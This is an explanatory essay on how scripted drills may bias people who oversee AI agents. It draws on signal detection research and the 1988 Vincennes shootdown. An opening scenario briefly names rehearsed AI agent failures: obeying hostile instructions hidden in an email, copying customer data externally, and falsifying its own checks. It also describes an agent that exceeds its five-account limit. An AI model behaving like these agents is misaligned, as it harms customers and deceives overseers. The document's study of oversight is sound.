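# Expectancy bias in human overseers of AI systems after scripted training

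## What overseers do and how expectation can mislead them

Expectancy bias is the tendency to perceive or report what one expects even when the evidence differs. Rehearsing known failures, for example in red-team exercises where colleagues play the attacker, may lead overseers of AI systems to misread a failure that nobody rehearsed. No known study has tested this whole claim on people who oversee AI, so the case for it rests on related evidence from warships, cockpits, control rooms and laboratories.

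Suppose a company uses AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to correct billing errors. Its overseer has spent a month practising on three failures: an agent obeys hostile instructions hidden in an email, an agent copies customer data to an outside address, and an agent falsifies its own checks. Later, an agent starts changing accounts unrelated to its task, and the overseer sees that it has just opened a customer's email. The log shows that the first wrong change came four minutes before the agent opened the email, but the overseer takes the gap for a delay in the log. The overseer concludes that the email contained hostile instructions, quarantines it and restarts the agent from its saved notes. But the email was harmless. While condensing its notes, the agent had dropped the line that limited it to five accounts, and the restart loads the same faulty notes.

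### The work of oversight

An overseer is a person who monitors an AI or other automated system and can question, stop or correct it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe this work as a loop in which overseers monitor the system, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, decide what to do, and intervene or choose to do nothing. What they then observe starts the loop again. A radiologist who overrules an AI reading of a head scan goes through the loop in real time. Developers who watch for a slow decline in the system's accuracy and compliance officers who enforce legal duties follow the same steps with other material, often over weeks.

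How closely a person can check an AI system's actions depends on how oversight is arranged. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual division: a human in the loop approves each decision, a human on the loop monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. The human on the loop has a particular difficulty, because monitoring for exceptions works only if some signal distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones.

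Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that some overseers are experts in the task itself and others have trained specifically to detect AI failures. In their workshops, psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each. They had 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. Overseers with so little time have to choose what to check, and they choose partly by what they expect to find.

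Gaube and colleagues say that successful monitoring requires the relevant cues to be available and the overseer to notice them and interpret them correctly. They recommend training that directs attention to relevant cues, and they note that prior beliefs and experience help shape interpretation. The same course can direct an overseer's attention to a cue and influence how the overseer interprets it. The billing overseer had the timestamp and noticed it, but misinterpreted it.

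### Drills and evaluation scenarios

In a drill, organisers present overseers with a failure or attack, having decided beforehand what signs it will show and how a good trainee should respond. An evaluation scenario is a situation that testers construct to see how an AI system behaves. It typically contains a task, tools, simulated files or accounts, an opportunity to misbehave and a rule for scoring the outcome. Although the scenario tests the system, people judge the results, and someone who has read several hundred transcripts forms an idea of what misbehaviour looks like.

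In scripted training, the designers fix the events, cues and correct responses in advance, so trainees can largely predict them. A novel failure is one whose cause or signs differ from those the overseer has practised on. Other people may already know it, as engineers in the same building might know about the condensed notes in the billing example.

### Expectancy bias and its neighbours

Four closely related biases can occur here, and variations of the billing case can illustrate each one. The overseer who read the four-minute gap as a logging delay showed expectancy bias, because they saw the evidence but interpreted it to fit the story they expected. If the overseer had searched the email for suspicious wording and never opened the agent's notes, that would have been confirmation bias, the tendency to seek or favour evidence that supports what one already believes. The two often occur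 together, and an expectation formed in a drill can lead to both.

Automation bias, by contrast, comes from the machine's own advice. It means following an automated recommendation without giving contrary evidence due weight. If a monitoring tool had wrongly labelled the event "hostile email" and the overseer had accepted the label, that would be a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from the system. Missing a problem because the system did not flag it is an omission error. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 simulation of an engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots using it shut down that engine, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. They argue that the term applies only when contrary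 evidence was available, so a pilot who follows bad advice with nothing to contradict it has made an error but has not shown the bias. Expectancy bias should carry the same condition, because otherwise every wrong guess would count as bias.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found complacency where several tasks compete for the operator's attention. They treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping products of how people allocate attention, and they concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. This is a good reason for any study of drills to separate automation bias from expectancy bias, which training is suspected of causing.

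Scenario fulfillment means unconsciously making data fit a preconceived scenario. The phrase comes from the investigation of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Scenario fixation means holding to a rehearsed account of events after the evidence contradicts it. The billing overseer has shown scenario fulfillment. If the restarted agent kept altering accounts and the overseer looked for a second hostile email, that would be scenario fixation.

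### Frequency, kind and response

Drills may mislead people in three separate ways, by distorting their beliefs about how often failures occur, what kind of failure is likely, or which response is appropriate.

These errors affect overseers' behaviour in different ways. An overseer who overestimates the frequency of failure will raise too many alarms. One who has the wrong idea of which kinds of failure occur may raise the right number of alarms but misidentify some of the failures. An overseer can also identify a failure correctly and still apply the remedy they practised. For example, one who distrusts the agent's notes may restart the agent from them anyway, because a restart ended every drill. An experiment that records only whether people raised an alarm can therefore test the claim about frequency but not the other two. To test those, experimenters need a held-out failure, a type they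 keep out of training. This lets them measure transfer, the extent to which training improves performance in situations it did not cover.

### When expectation is rational

Using expectations is what a careful person ought to do with ambiguous evidence. Bayes' rule gives the exact form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a failure before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely that evidence is if there is a failure than if there is none. The prior odds should come from the base rate, which is how often failures occur in a stated set of cases.

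Suppose a warning sign is 20 times more likely during a failure than in normal operation. In a drill where half of all cases are failures, the odds of failure are 1 to 1 before the sign appears and 20 to 1 after, a chance of about 95%. In live operation, where perhaps one session in 1,000 goes wrong, the odds are 1 to 999 before the sign and 20 to 999 after, a chance of about 2%. An overseer who assumes the drill's failure rate in live operation will put the chance of failure at about 95% when it is about 2%.

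Expectations about the kind of failure have the opposite effect, causing overseers to miss a failure that is present. Suppose a clue, such as the four-minute gap, favours an unrehearsed failure over a rehearsed one by 5 to 1. If training has left the overseer with prior odds of 1 to 99 on an unrehearsed failure, the clue raises its probability to about 5%. If one in five live failures is actually unrehearsed, the prior odds should be 1 to 4, and the same clue raises the probability to 56%. The trained overseer would need three independent clues of that strength to reach the probability that a well-calibrated colleague reaches with one. An overseer who never considers unrehearsed failures is even worse off, because no evidence can raise a prior of zero.

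Whether an overseer should intervene depends on the possible harms as well as the chance of failure. At a 2% chance of failure, intervening is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than about fifty times the harm or lost time a needless intervention would cause. Opening the log for a minute easily meets that condition, but shutting down a hospital's triage system may not. A drill in which the failure is always real and stopping the system never has a downside gives overseers no practice in weighing these harms.

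Rehearsal can still be rational. A trainee who learns that half the cases in a drill are failures has learned something true about it. The error comes from expecting the same failure rate in another set of cases.

### Measuring detection

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions made on noisy evidence, separates how well people can tell two states apart from how readily they report one of them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose it as a framework for studying how overseers detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. A hit is a failure that the overseer reports, a miss is a failure that goes unreported, and a false alarm is a normal case reported as a failure. Write H for the share of failures reported and F for the share of normal cases reported as failures. Then

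sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Sensitivity is how well a person tells failures from normal cases. The criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting one. It is zero for someone who leans neither way and negative for someone quick to report.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) contains a worked example about memory for faces whose numbers apply directly to overseers. A cautious overseer reports 84 of 100 failures and raises 16 false alarms on 100 normal cases. An eager one reports 98 of the failures but also 50 of the normal cases. Both have a d′ of about 2 and differ only in criterion, which is 0 for the cautious overseer and about −1 for the eager one. If a month of drills made the cautious overseer as eager as the other, the hit rate would rise from 84% to 98%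 and the organisers would probably be pleased, though the overseer would be no better at recognising a failure. In 1,000 live sessions containing one failure, false alarms would rise from about 160 to about 500.

Wixted also warns against testing people on only one of the two states. A drill that contains only failures has this flaw, since a trainee who reports everything scores 100%.

A strict criterion is not necessarily a mistake. If d′ is 2, one case in 1,000 is a failure, and misses and false alarms are equally harmful, the criterion that minimises total harm is about 3.5. At that criterion, the overseer would report fewer than one in a hundred failures. If a miss is a thousand times as harmful as a false alarm, the best criterion is almost exactly zero. Judging whether drills have damaged an overseer's criterion therefore requires knowing the base rate of failures and the harm done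 by each kind of error.

### A wrong prior and a distorted perception

An expectation can mislead in two ways that look alike from outside. An overseer may read the evidence correctly and combine it with the wrong prior. Or the expectation may alter the reading itself, so that a clue worth 5 to 1 goes into the sum as worth nothing. The second error counts the expectation twice, once as the prior and again disguised as evidence. For the novel failure above, the overseer's final belief depends on both:

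| Prior odds on a novel failure | Clue read correctly (5 to 1) | Clue read as neutral (1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (accurate) | 56% | 20% |
| 1 to 99 (from drills) | 5% | 1% |

Correcting only the prior leaves the overseer at 20%, and correcting only the reading leaves 5%.

The criterion, c, cannot distinguish perceptual bias from response bias, although many believe it can. In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues simulated observers who judged lines as long or short while a visual illusion stretched or shrank the lines' apparent length by 13%. The illusion changed c but not d′, even though the simulated observers never changed their decision rule.

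Bang and Rahnev (2017), in *Stimulus expectation alters decision criterion but not sensory signal*, gave 30 people hints about which way a rapid series of striped patches tilted, either before the patches appeared or half a second after they had gone. A late hint cannot change what a person saw, yet late hints shifted the decision criterion more than early ones did (0.82 versus 0.46). Even the larger shift fell short of the ideal 1.13, so participants made too little use of an accurate expectation.

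Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues came closest to measuring perception directly in *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience* (2025). Their 204 participants saw a line and then either judged whether it was longer or shorter than a reference or redrew its length with a mouse, without knowing which task would follow. When long lines were three times as common as short ones, people called more lines long but did not redraw them as longer. A visual illusion changed both the judgements and the drawings. This is the best evidence that people can hold a wrong expectation without it distorting what they see.

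Confidence shifted with both the base rates and the illusion, so an overseer's certainty does not reveal which error is at work. *Prior Expectations Bias Confidence Judgments Through Parietal Alpha‐Band Modulation* (Tarasi, Pasini and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 75 people who were told that a target had a 67%, 50% or 33% chance of appearing. As the chance fell, their criterion for reporting a target rose from −0.02 to 0.42 to 0.69, while their sensitivity (d′) held steady. They were more confident when their answer matched the expectation, but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

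Long practice may have a different effect. In *Prior probability cues bias sensory encoding with increasing task exposure*, Walsh, McGovern and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity in 12 people over an average of 5,750 trials each. Participants prepared to give the expected answer from the earliest trials. A bias in the visual response to the evidence itself emerged only with extended exposure, and the cues' effect on speed and accuracy did not grow with it. The sample is small and the effect subtle, but the result leaves open the possibility that a few days of drills shift only the prior, while years of similar drills alter what people perceive. All these experiments used simple patterns on a screen, and reading an agent's log takes much more interpretation than judging the length of a line.

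To counter a wrong prior, trainers can give overseers base rates from live operation, mix many ordinary sessions into practice, and include failures from outside the syllabus. Better statistics do little against a distorted reading, but it should help to record the evidence before the expectation can affect how it is read. The overseer can write out the order of events before seeing the alert's label, or a colleague who has not heard the suspicion can read the same log.

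## The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The airliner was climbing away from Bandar Abbas, Iran, on a scheduled flight to Dubai, but the cruiser's crew believed it was an F-14 fighter descending to attack them. Investigators could compare what the crew reported with what the ship's instruments showed, because the ship's computers had recorded the radar data and many of the operators' button presses.

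The fullest account is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty completed in less than four weeks. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, each added an endorsement giving his own opinions. All three thought that Captain Will Rogers III, who commanded the ship, had acted reasonably on the information he had, but they disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes had mattered.

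### From take-off to missile launch

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that can track several hundred aircraft and ships at once. The Aegis operators sat at consoles in the combat information centre. When the airliner took off at 10:17 Iranian time, the ship had been firing on Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. The ship entered Iranian waters during that fight.

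Rogers concentrated on the gunboats and relied on an officer beside him, call sign Golf Whiskey, to assess air threats and advise him whether to fire. An identification supervisor identified each aircraft, and a tactical information coordinator called out aircraft data over the ship's internal voice circuit. An anti-air warfare coordinator was supposed to direct the air-defence consoles, but Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer from that post to Golf Whiskey. Crist thought that, because the replacement was inexperienced, the ship had no second check on what the operators reported.

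The ship's radar picked up the airliner at 47 nautical miles. American crews in the Gulf had a standing order to label every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator gave the airliner that label. The identification supervisor checked a list of commercial flights but did not find Flight 655, which was running 27 minutes late.

He also queried the aircraft electronically through a system called identification friend or foe, in which a radio on the aircraft, the transponder, answers with a code. Airliners answer in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use, but only military aircraft answer in Mode II. Flight 655 sent Mode III code 6760 from take-off until the missiles struck, but the supervisor's unit also displayed Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s.

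Fogarty concluded that the military code could have come from another aircraft, parked at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor's unit accepted replies only from a chosen area, called the range gate, which he had to move by hand. He selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The marker on his screen moved with the airliner, but the range gate stayed near the airfield, where any military aircraft on the ground could reply. That day, a layer of air close to the sea was trapping radio waves and carrying them much further than usual.

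At about 10:20 the supervisor announced a possible F-14 over the voice circuit, and another operator labeled the aircraft's symbol "F-14" on a large screen, which could show course and speed but not altitude. A minute later an officer jumped up and told Rogers and Golf Whiskey that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Meanwhile one of the ship's guns had jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and equipment fell off the consoles.

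The label also appeared in the radio warnings. In the first, on the military distress frequency, the operator asked an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" to state its intentions. Three minutes later, the same operator addressed an "Iranian F-14". Warnings on the civil distress frequency stayed neutral, but Fogarty judged that they did not make clear which aircraft they were for. He thought the pilot, busy with the climb and with two control centres, was probably not listening to that frequency.

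Golf Whiskey had told the regional commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. At 20 miles Rogers held fire, because the ship had detected no radar signals typical of a fighter. Soon after the aircraft passed 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending and accelerating. According to Crist, he repeated this at every gap in the conversation and finally shouted it. Golf Whiskey passed the reports to Rogers as fact without checking the display in front of him, which showed the altitude rising. He later testified that he had "no reason to doubt" the men who made the reports. Rogers turned the firing key at 10:24:05. Thirty-eight seconds later the first missile hit the airliner at 13,500 feet.

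| | What the crew reported or recalled | What the ship recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder reply | Mode II, code 1100 | Mode III, code 6760, throughout |
| Altitude | Falling, to about 7,800 feet | Rising steadily to 13,500 feet |
| Speed | Rising to about 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Course | Veering out of the airway | Almost straight, inside the airway |

*Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) points out that the ship did not record its internal voice circuits, so the wording of the reports in the middle column comes from memory. Some of those memories had the timing wrong. For example, the airliner did descend through 7,800 feet, but only 33 seconds after the missile had hit it.

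### Why the crew reported a descent

Fogarty could not reconcile the reports of a descent with the recordings, so he consulted a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy's Medical Corps. Based on their advice, he suggested that the crew had been under stress, had focused too narrowly and had distorted the data without realising it. To him, the tactical information coordinator appeared to have unconsciously distorted the data to fit "a preconceived scenario" after the Mode II report. He called this scenario fulfillment. Crist considered it the most reasonable explanation, arguing that the coordinator's own display must have shown the aircraft climbing, so the coordinator could not have been reading from it.

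Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation. The coordinator was calling out the aircraft's range as well as its altitude. He might have given only the range, which others took for altitude, or he might have confused the two figures on his display.

Such a swap is easy to believe because the airliner was flying at 12,370 feet when it was 12 nautical miles away, so its altitude in thousands of feet nearly matched its range in miles. The range then fell to eleven, ten and nine miles while the altitude rose towards 13,000 feet. Anyone who mistook miles for thousands of feet would have perceived a descent of exactly 1,000 feet per mile, the rate Crist attributed to the coordinator's reports. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. These coincidences make a swap at least as plausible as an unconscious distortion, though they do not prove that he swapped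 the figures.

The two explanations are compatible. A swap would explain where the falling numbers came from, but not why people who had watched the aircraft climb for six minutes accepted them. An expectation of attack could well explain that.

Rogers blames confusion with a second aircraft. Dotterway (1992) interviewed him for a master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, which sets out his explanation. The Vincennes first gave the airliner track number 4474. The frigate USS Sides reported the same aircraft as 4131, and the Aegis computers adopted that number and released 4474 for reuse without alerting anyone. Another ship then assigned 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft descending about 110 miles away. On this account, when Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, someone typed in the old number and read him the A-6's data.

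The recordings partly support this account. At about 10:22 an operator selected the aircraft newly assigned track number 4474 for five seconds. It was flying at 448 knots, much closer to the speed the crew reported than the airliner's true speed was. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), writing as director of the Navy's history command, presents the track-number mix-up as established fact. Fogarty had concluded that no mix-up occurred because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but this does not address Rogers's complaint about the reuse of 4474.

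Timing is a bigger problem for his explanation. The system had dropped 4474 by about 10:23:40, forty seconds after the operator selected it, and the coordinator's reports of a descent came later. The second aircraft may therefore explain the speed that people remembered, and perhaps one operator's early mention of a descent at more than 20 miles, but it does not easily explain the reports that reached Rogers just before he fired.

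A Navy medical team quoted by Roberts also disagreed. It spent three days with the crew in early August, after Fogarty had reported, and considered it "highly implausible" that five or more people, most of them experienced, would all misperceive their displays in the same way. That objection depends on each of them having misread a display, but Crowe doubted that the witnesses had reached their conclusions independently. One man who reported a drop of 5,000 to 6,000 feet sat at a console that did not show altitude, so he must have got it from someone else. One person's mistaken report on a shared circuit could account for most of the agreement.

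### The argument over expectancy bias

On 6 October 1988 five psychologists representing the American Psychological Association testified to a panel of the House Armed Services Committee. One of them, Richard Nisbett of the University of Michigan, attributed the error to expectancy bias. He argued that the crew perceived the aircraft as behaving like an attacker because they believed it was hostile, much as people in a well-known experiment misidentified playing cards printed in the wrong colour. The panel worked from Fogarty's report and its endorsements. Roberts found their confidence surprising, given what the team that visited the ship had written.

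Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experienced people make decisions under pressure, rejected the diagnosis in his book *Sources of Power*. *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research* (Collins, 2018) quotes his argument. In the month before the incident, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 (83%) of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two (1.3%) to commercial ones. A crew that had just challenged an aircraft therefore had good reason to think it was military.

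Klein then imagined that Rogers had held his fire and an F-14 had attacked the ship. In that case, he said, the same psychologists would have accused the crew of ignoring the base rate. If a crew that turns out to be wrong is called biased whether it acted on its expectations or set them aside, the diagnosis can be applied to any disaster and doesn't explain why it happened. Klein also doubted that trained people would misreport clear numbers. He thought the crew had waited until the last moment, at some risk to themselves, because they feared making a mistake. The record supports his point about waiting, since Rogers let the aircraft come about 10 miles closer than the point at which he had said he would fire.

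His base rate is less reliable, and Collins doubts that the share of challenged aircraft is the right one to use. Crews challenge aircraft that already worry them, so the list of challenges leaves out nearly all the airliners that flew past without alarming anyone. More than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, or over 4,000 in a month, of which American ships challenged two.

That larger total is misleading in the other direction, because most of those flights never headed towards a warship from an Iranian military airfield. Departures from Bandar Abbas are a better comparison. The timetable for 3 July listed ten civilian flights, which apparently made up six departures. F-14s had been flying about one patrol a day from the same airfield, and in early June pairs of fighters had flown nearly two a day. On this rough count, an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas was about twice as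 likely to be civilian as to be a fighter. But Flight 655 left during a gunfight, when no airliner was due, and Iranian fighters had flown during a similar fight in April. Those facts could easily have reversed the odds, so it was reasonable to start by believing that the aircraft was military.

The base rate can justify suspecting that a climbing aircraft is an F-14, however, but not reporting that it is descending. The recordings also avoid Klein's dilemma, because they give a standard that does not depend on how events turned out. If the aircraft had been an F-14 climbing through 12,000 feet, the report of a descent would still have been wrong. Klein's objection is strong against people who use hindsight to condemn the F-14 label or the decision to fire, but much weaker against the charge that the crew misreported the altitude.

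### Whether the mistakes decided the outcome

Crowe found the false report of a descent the most puzzling of the crew's mistakes, but he doubted that any of them was critical. Without the F-14 label, he argued, the aircraft would have remained an unidentified contact that the crew assumed to be hostile, and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. He thought the Mode II code proved little, since an attacker could send a civilian code or none at all, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked the ship. Crowe gave more weight to the gunfight, the shared airfield, the direct approach, the unanswered warnings, the lack of radar emissions and the shortage of time. He wrote that Rogers had every right to connect the aircraft with the gunboats until someone proved otherwise, which no one did.

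Others in the chain of command gave the mistakes more weight. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers. He also wrote that altitude was one of the most useful signs of peaceful intent. Crist also imposed an administrative censure on an officer whose name the US Department of Defense removed from the published copy. Crowe recommended against the censure, and Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci ordered it withdrawn.

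Rogers had already held his fire once because a sign he expected from a fighter was missing. This suggests contrary evidence could still influence him, and a correct report that the aircraft was climbing through 12,000 feet might have done so again. But he believed his missiles would become less effective inside 10 miles, so he had little time left to change his mind.

If Crowe is right, the case is less about the crew's perception than about their criterion for judging the aircraft hostile. They began by assuming that it was an enemy, and they needed proof to clear it. Their instructions made such proof hard to find. Supplementary rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a ship may fire, warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, which would probably come from a craft that seemed to be behaving normally until it struck.

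Under that warning, flying in an airway and sending a civilian code could not show that an aircraft was harmless, because a disguised attacker would do the same. In terms of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of each reassuring clue moves towards 1. Silence on the military distress frequency was just as uninformative, because ships arriving in the Gulf had been briefed that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on it.

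### How USS Sides read the same aircraft

USS Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and tracked the airliner from 10:18. Its captain, David Carlson, heard the Vincennes's crew identify the aircraft as an F-14. According to Cox, he ordered radio warnings and then pointed his missile-control radar at it, expecting this to set off a cockpit alarm that a military pilot would react to. The aircraft did not react, sent out no fighter radar signals and kept climbing, so Carlson concluded that it was an airliner. He assumed that the Vincennes's crew, with their better radar, could tell this too, and did not pass on his conclusion.

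In the evidence Fogarty collected, Carlson also cited how far from his ship the aircraft would pass, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and precedent. Two of his crew remembered recognising the transponder code as a regular commercial flight's and telling a senior officer, who did not recall being told.

Both captains noticed that the aircraft was not emitting fighter radar signals. Carlson took this as evidence that it was not an F-14. Rogers at first did the same, but he also reasoned that F-14s can fly with their radar switched off, and he eventually fired anyway.

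Rogers had also ordered his crew to point a missile-control radar at the aircraft. The recordings indicate that the operators had not finished the required button sequence by the time he turned the firing key. Golf Whiskey remembered that the aircraft seemed to veer towards another American ship after the order, although its recorded course barely changed. He apparently recalled a reaction to a radar signal that his ship had not yet sent. This memory is better evidence of expectancy than the disputed altitude, because neither a swapped figure nor a reused track number would explain it.

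Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, based his organisational explanation on the contrast between the two ships. He distinguished control, which means running a system according to a model that is supposed to cover every situation, from management. Under control, operators fit events into the model and correct any deviation. Management means accepting that some uncertainty will remain and revising a rough picture as events unfold, as a goalkeeper does when watching an attack develop.

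Rochlin thought the Vincennes' equipment and training had prepared its crew for control. They expected to activate an elaborate defence in which the only uncertainty came from an enemy trying to deceive them. They had neither the time nor the training to think up other explanations quickly, so they reacted "within the script they were already playing". The crew of the Sides, with simpler equipment, were free to try out different explanations until one fitted. Rochlin gave little weight to stress, since any warship's crew has to work under it.

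Rochlin comes closer than Fogarty to blaming the crew's preparation, but he overstates his comparison of the two ships by describing their circumstances as precisely the same. The airliner was flying towards the Vincennes and would only pass the Sides. The Vincennes was also in a gun battle and had a jammed gun. Being wrong was less dangerous for Carlson than Rogers believed it was for him. The Sides case shows that the available evidence was good enough to identify an airliner, but not that different training would have led the crew of the Vincennes to do so.

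### What the crew had practised

Fogarty's findings of fact include a detailed training record for the Vincennes. It covers training against attacks by boats, aircraft and shore-launched Silkworm anti-ship missiles.

| Date in 1988 | Training | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| 5–8 February | Middle East exercise | A simulated escort mission with terrorist aircraft, terrorist small boats, swimmers and Silkworm missiles |
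| 8–19 April | Fleet exercise, left early | Air strikes, Silkworm attacks, fast patrol boats and rules of engagement |
| 6–20 May | Three rules-of-engagement exercises | Interpreting the current Gulf rules and responding correctly |
| 9–12 May | Exercises off the Philippines | A mock strike by 17 aircraft, two live missile firings, and patrol boats by day and night |
| 21–24 May | Training with a carrier group | Air strikes, Silkworm attacks and work with the carrier's aircraft |

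The Navy sent the ship to the Gulf at short notice, so it missed two more Middle East exercises that ships normally completed off California and Hawaii. The ship still held the highest readiness ratings. Fogarty judged that the crew was adequately trained for its mission and that its air-defence team was experienced and qualified, except in the anti-air warfare coordinator's post.

In the mock strike on 9 May, the crew had to pick out the 17 attackers from many other aircraft, including normal traffic around an American air base. They had therefore practised with harmless aircraft in view, but they told friend from enemy mainly by Mode IV, a transponder reply that identifies friendly military aircraft. Mode IV could not have helped them tell Flight 655 from an Iranian fighter, because neither Iranian airliners nor Iranian fighters send it.

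The drills therefore resembled the attack that the crew thought they were facing on 3 July. They had rehearsed against hostile aircraft and swarming small boats, and then they met real gunboats and an aircraft from the same country. It is tempting to conclude that the drills supplied the preconceived scenario. Fogarty did not find this, and neither did Crist or Crowe. It is an inference, and several other sources could have produced the same expectation:

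- Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas on about 25 June, and American commanders had warned of possible attacks around the 4 July holiday.
- In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark. Revised rules then stressed that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.
- The standing order had the crew treating the airliner as an enemy before they knew anything else about it. Crist ordered a correction to this guidance.
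- The gunfight made an air attack more likely, and an Iranian patrol aircraft to the west seemed to be in a position to guide one.

Rogers gave investigators sixteen reasons for regarding the aircraft as hostile, and Golf Whiskey added six more. They mentioned the F-14s, the holiday warnings and the fighters that had flown in April, but no drill. This is only weak evidence against an effect of the drills, because people often do not know what has shaped their expectations. A larger problem is that the Navy trained the crew for the attacks its intelligence staff expected, so the drills and the warnings had the same content. Separating their effects would require a comparison with a crew that received the same warnings but had trained differently.

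The missed exercises also make it harder to identify the right remedy. More drills would help if the crew erred because they had practised too little, but more of the same drills might make matters worse if they erred because they had practised the wrong mix.

The record does show training affecting the officers in another way, by building trust. Golf Whiskey said he had accepted the reports because they came from people he had worked with and knew to be reliable. Rogers had tried out his new arrangement of posts in exercises during May, and Crist wrote that nothing in the earlier training and drills could have warned him of its weakness. Successful drills had apparently given the officers confidence in the team without testing what would happen if a member passed on a false report.

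Fogarty recommended research into stress aboard modern warships, and the Navy later set up a programme on decision-making under stress. He also argued that ships that had to fight among airliners should train among them. In live missile exercises, some target drones could fly like airliners, with the correct transponder codes, close to others that imitate attackers. Alternatively, aircraft playing the enemy could pose as airliners. In such drills a crew can fail by firing at the wrong aircraft, which is impossible when every approaching target is an attacker. Fogarty addressed this advice to the Navy as a whole, which suggests that he saw a gap in training beyond one ship.

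## The US Navy's TADMUS research programme

The US Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme in response to the Vincennes disaster and the Iraqi attack on the USS Stark a year earlier. The Stark's crew had made the opposite error, failing to defend their ship against a real attacker. Training crews only to be slower to fire would have reduced the Vincennes error but made the Stark error more common, so the researchers had to make officers better at telling attackers from other aircraft.

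Green (1994) explains in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* that earlier Navy programmes had tried to give commanders more time by processing and displaying information faster. TADMUS concentrated on the decisions. Its researchers set out to define the critical decisions, measure how stress affects them, and develop principles for decision aids, training and displays. The Office of Naval Technology, and later the Office of Naval Research, sponsored the work. Navy laboratories in Orlando and San Diego took part, along with universities and contractors. By 1999 the programme had run for about nine years.

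### The simulated combat centre

The researchers tested officers on networked personal computers that imitated the consoles of an Aegis combat information centre. In a full team of six, the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's defence on the captain's behalf, made the main decisions. The other four supplied them with information: an electronic warfare supervisor, who reports radar signals, and, as on the Vincennes, an anti-air warfare coordinator, a tactical information coordinator and an identification supervisor. The researchers recorded the team's conversations, which no one had done on the Vincennes.

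Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, describe the scenarios, each set in the Persian Gulf among countries whose loyalties might shift and which flew some of the same aircraft types as American forces. One or more aircraft of uncertain origin approached the ship, or a ship it was protecting, and ignored warnings. The researchers varied how many contacts the team had to watch and how ambiguous those contacts were. At the end the aircraft flew away and the team never learned what its pilot had intended, as often happens at sea.

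Because there was no correct outcome to score, the researchers judged how teams reached their decisions. They asked, for example, whether a team had used every source of information and whether it had tried to get a pilot to reveal his intentions. The training was only partly scripted. The designers fixed the events, and role players read from a script, but the officers could not predict what was coming and often had several reasonable ways to respond.

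### What the first ten teams got wrong

Hutchins and Kowalski put ten pilot teams through three scenarios each, and an experienced observer noted 148 errors. The most common was losing track of the overall tactical picture (33 errors, 18 of them in one scenario). Team members also failed to act on what a colleague had told them (21) and were slow to detect or respond to an important aircraft (15), but they issued warnings too early only twice.

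These figures suggest that teams struggled more with attention and communication than with jumping to conclusions. But the observer's list consisted mostly of procedural lapses, including failure to verify a reported aircraft, which happened six times and is roughly what Golf Whiskey did on the Vincennes. The list had no category for errors like reporting that a climbing aircraft was descending, so the tally is little help in estimating how often officers misread evidence to fit their expectations.

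Transcripts of the teams' conversations show that in one scenario, team members repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant a hostile aircraft's, both in reports and in orders about possible threats. Trained people can therefore mix up track numbers even when no computer has reassigned them, though this does not show that Captain Rogers was right to blame such a mix-up.

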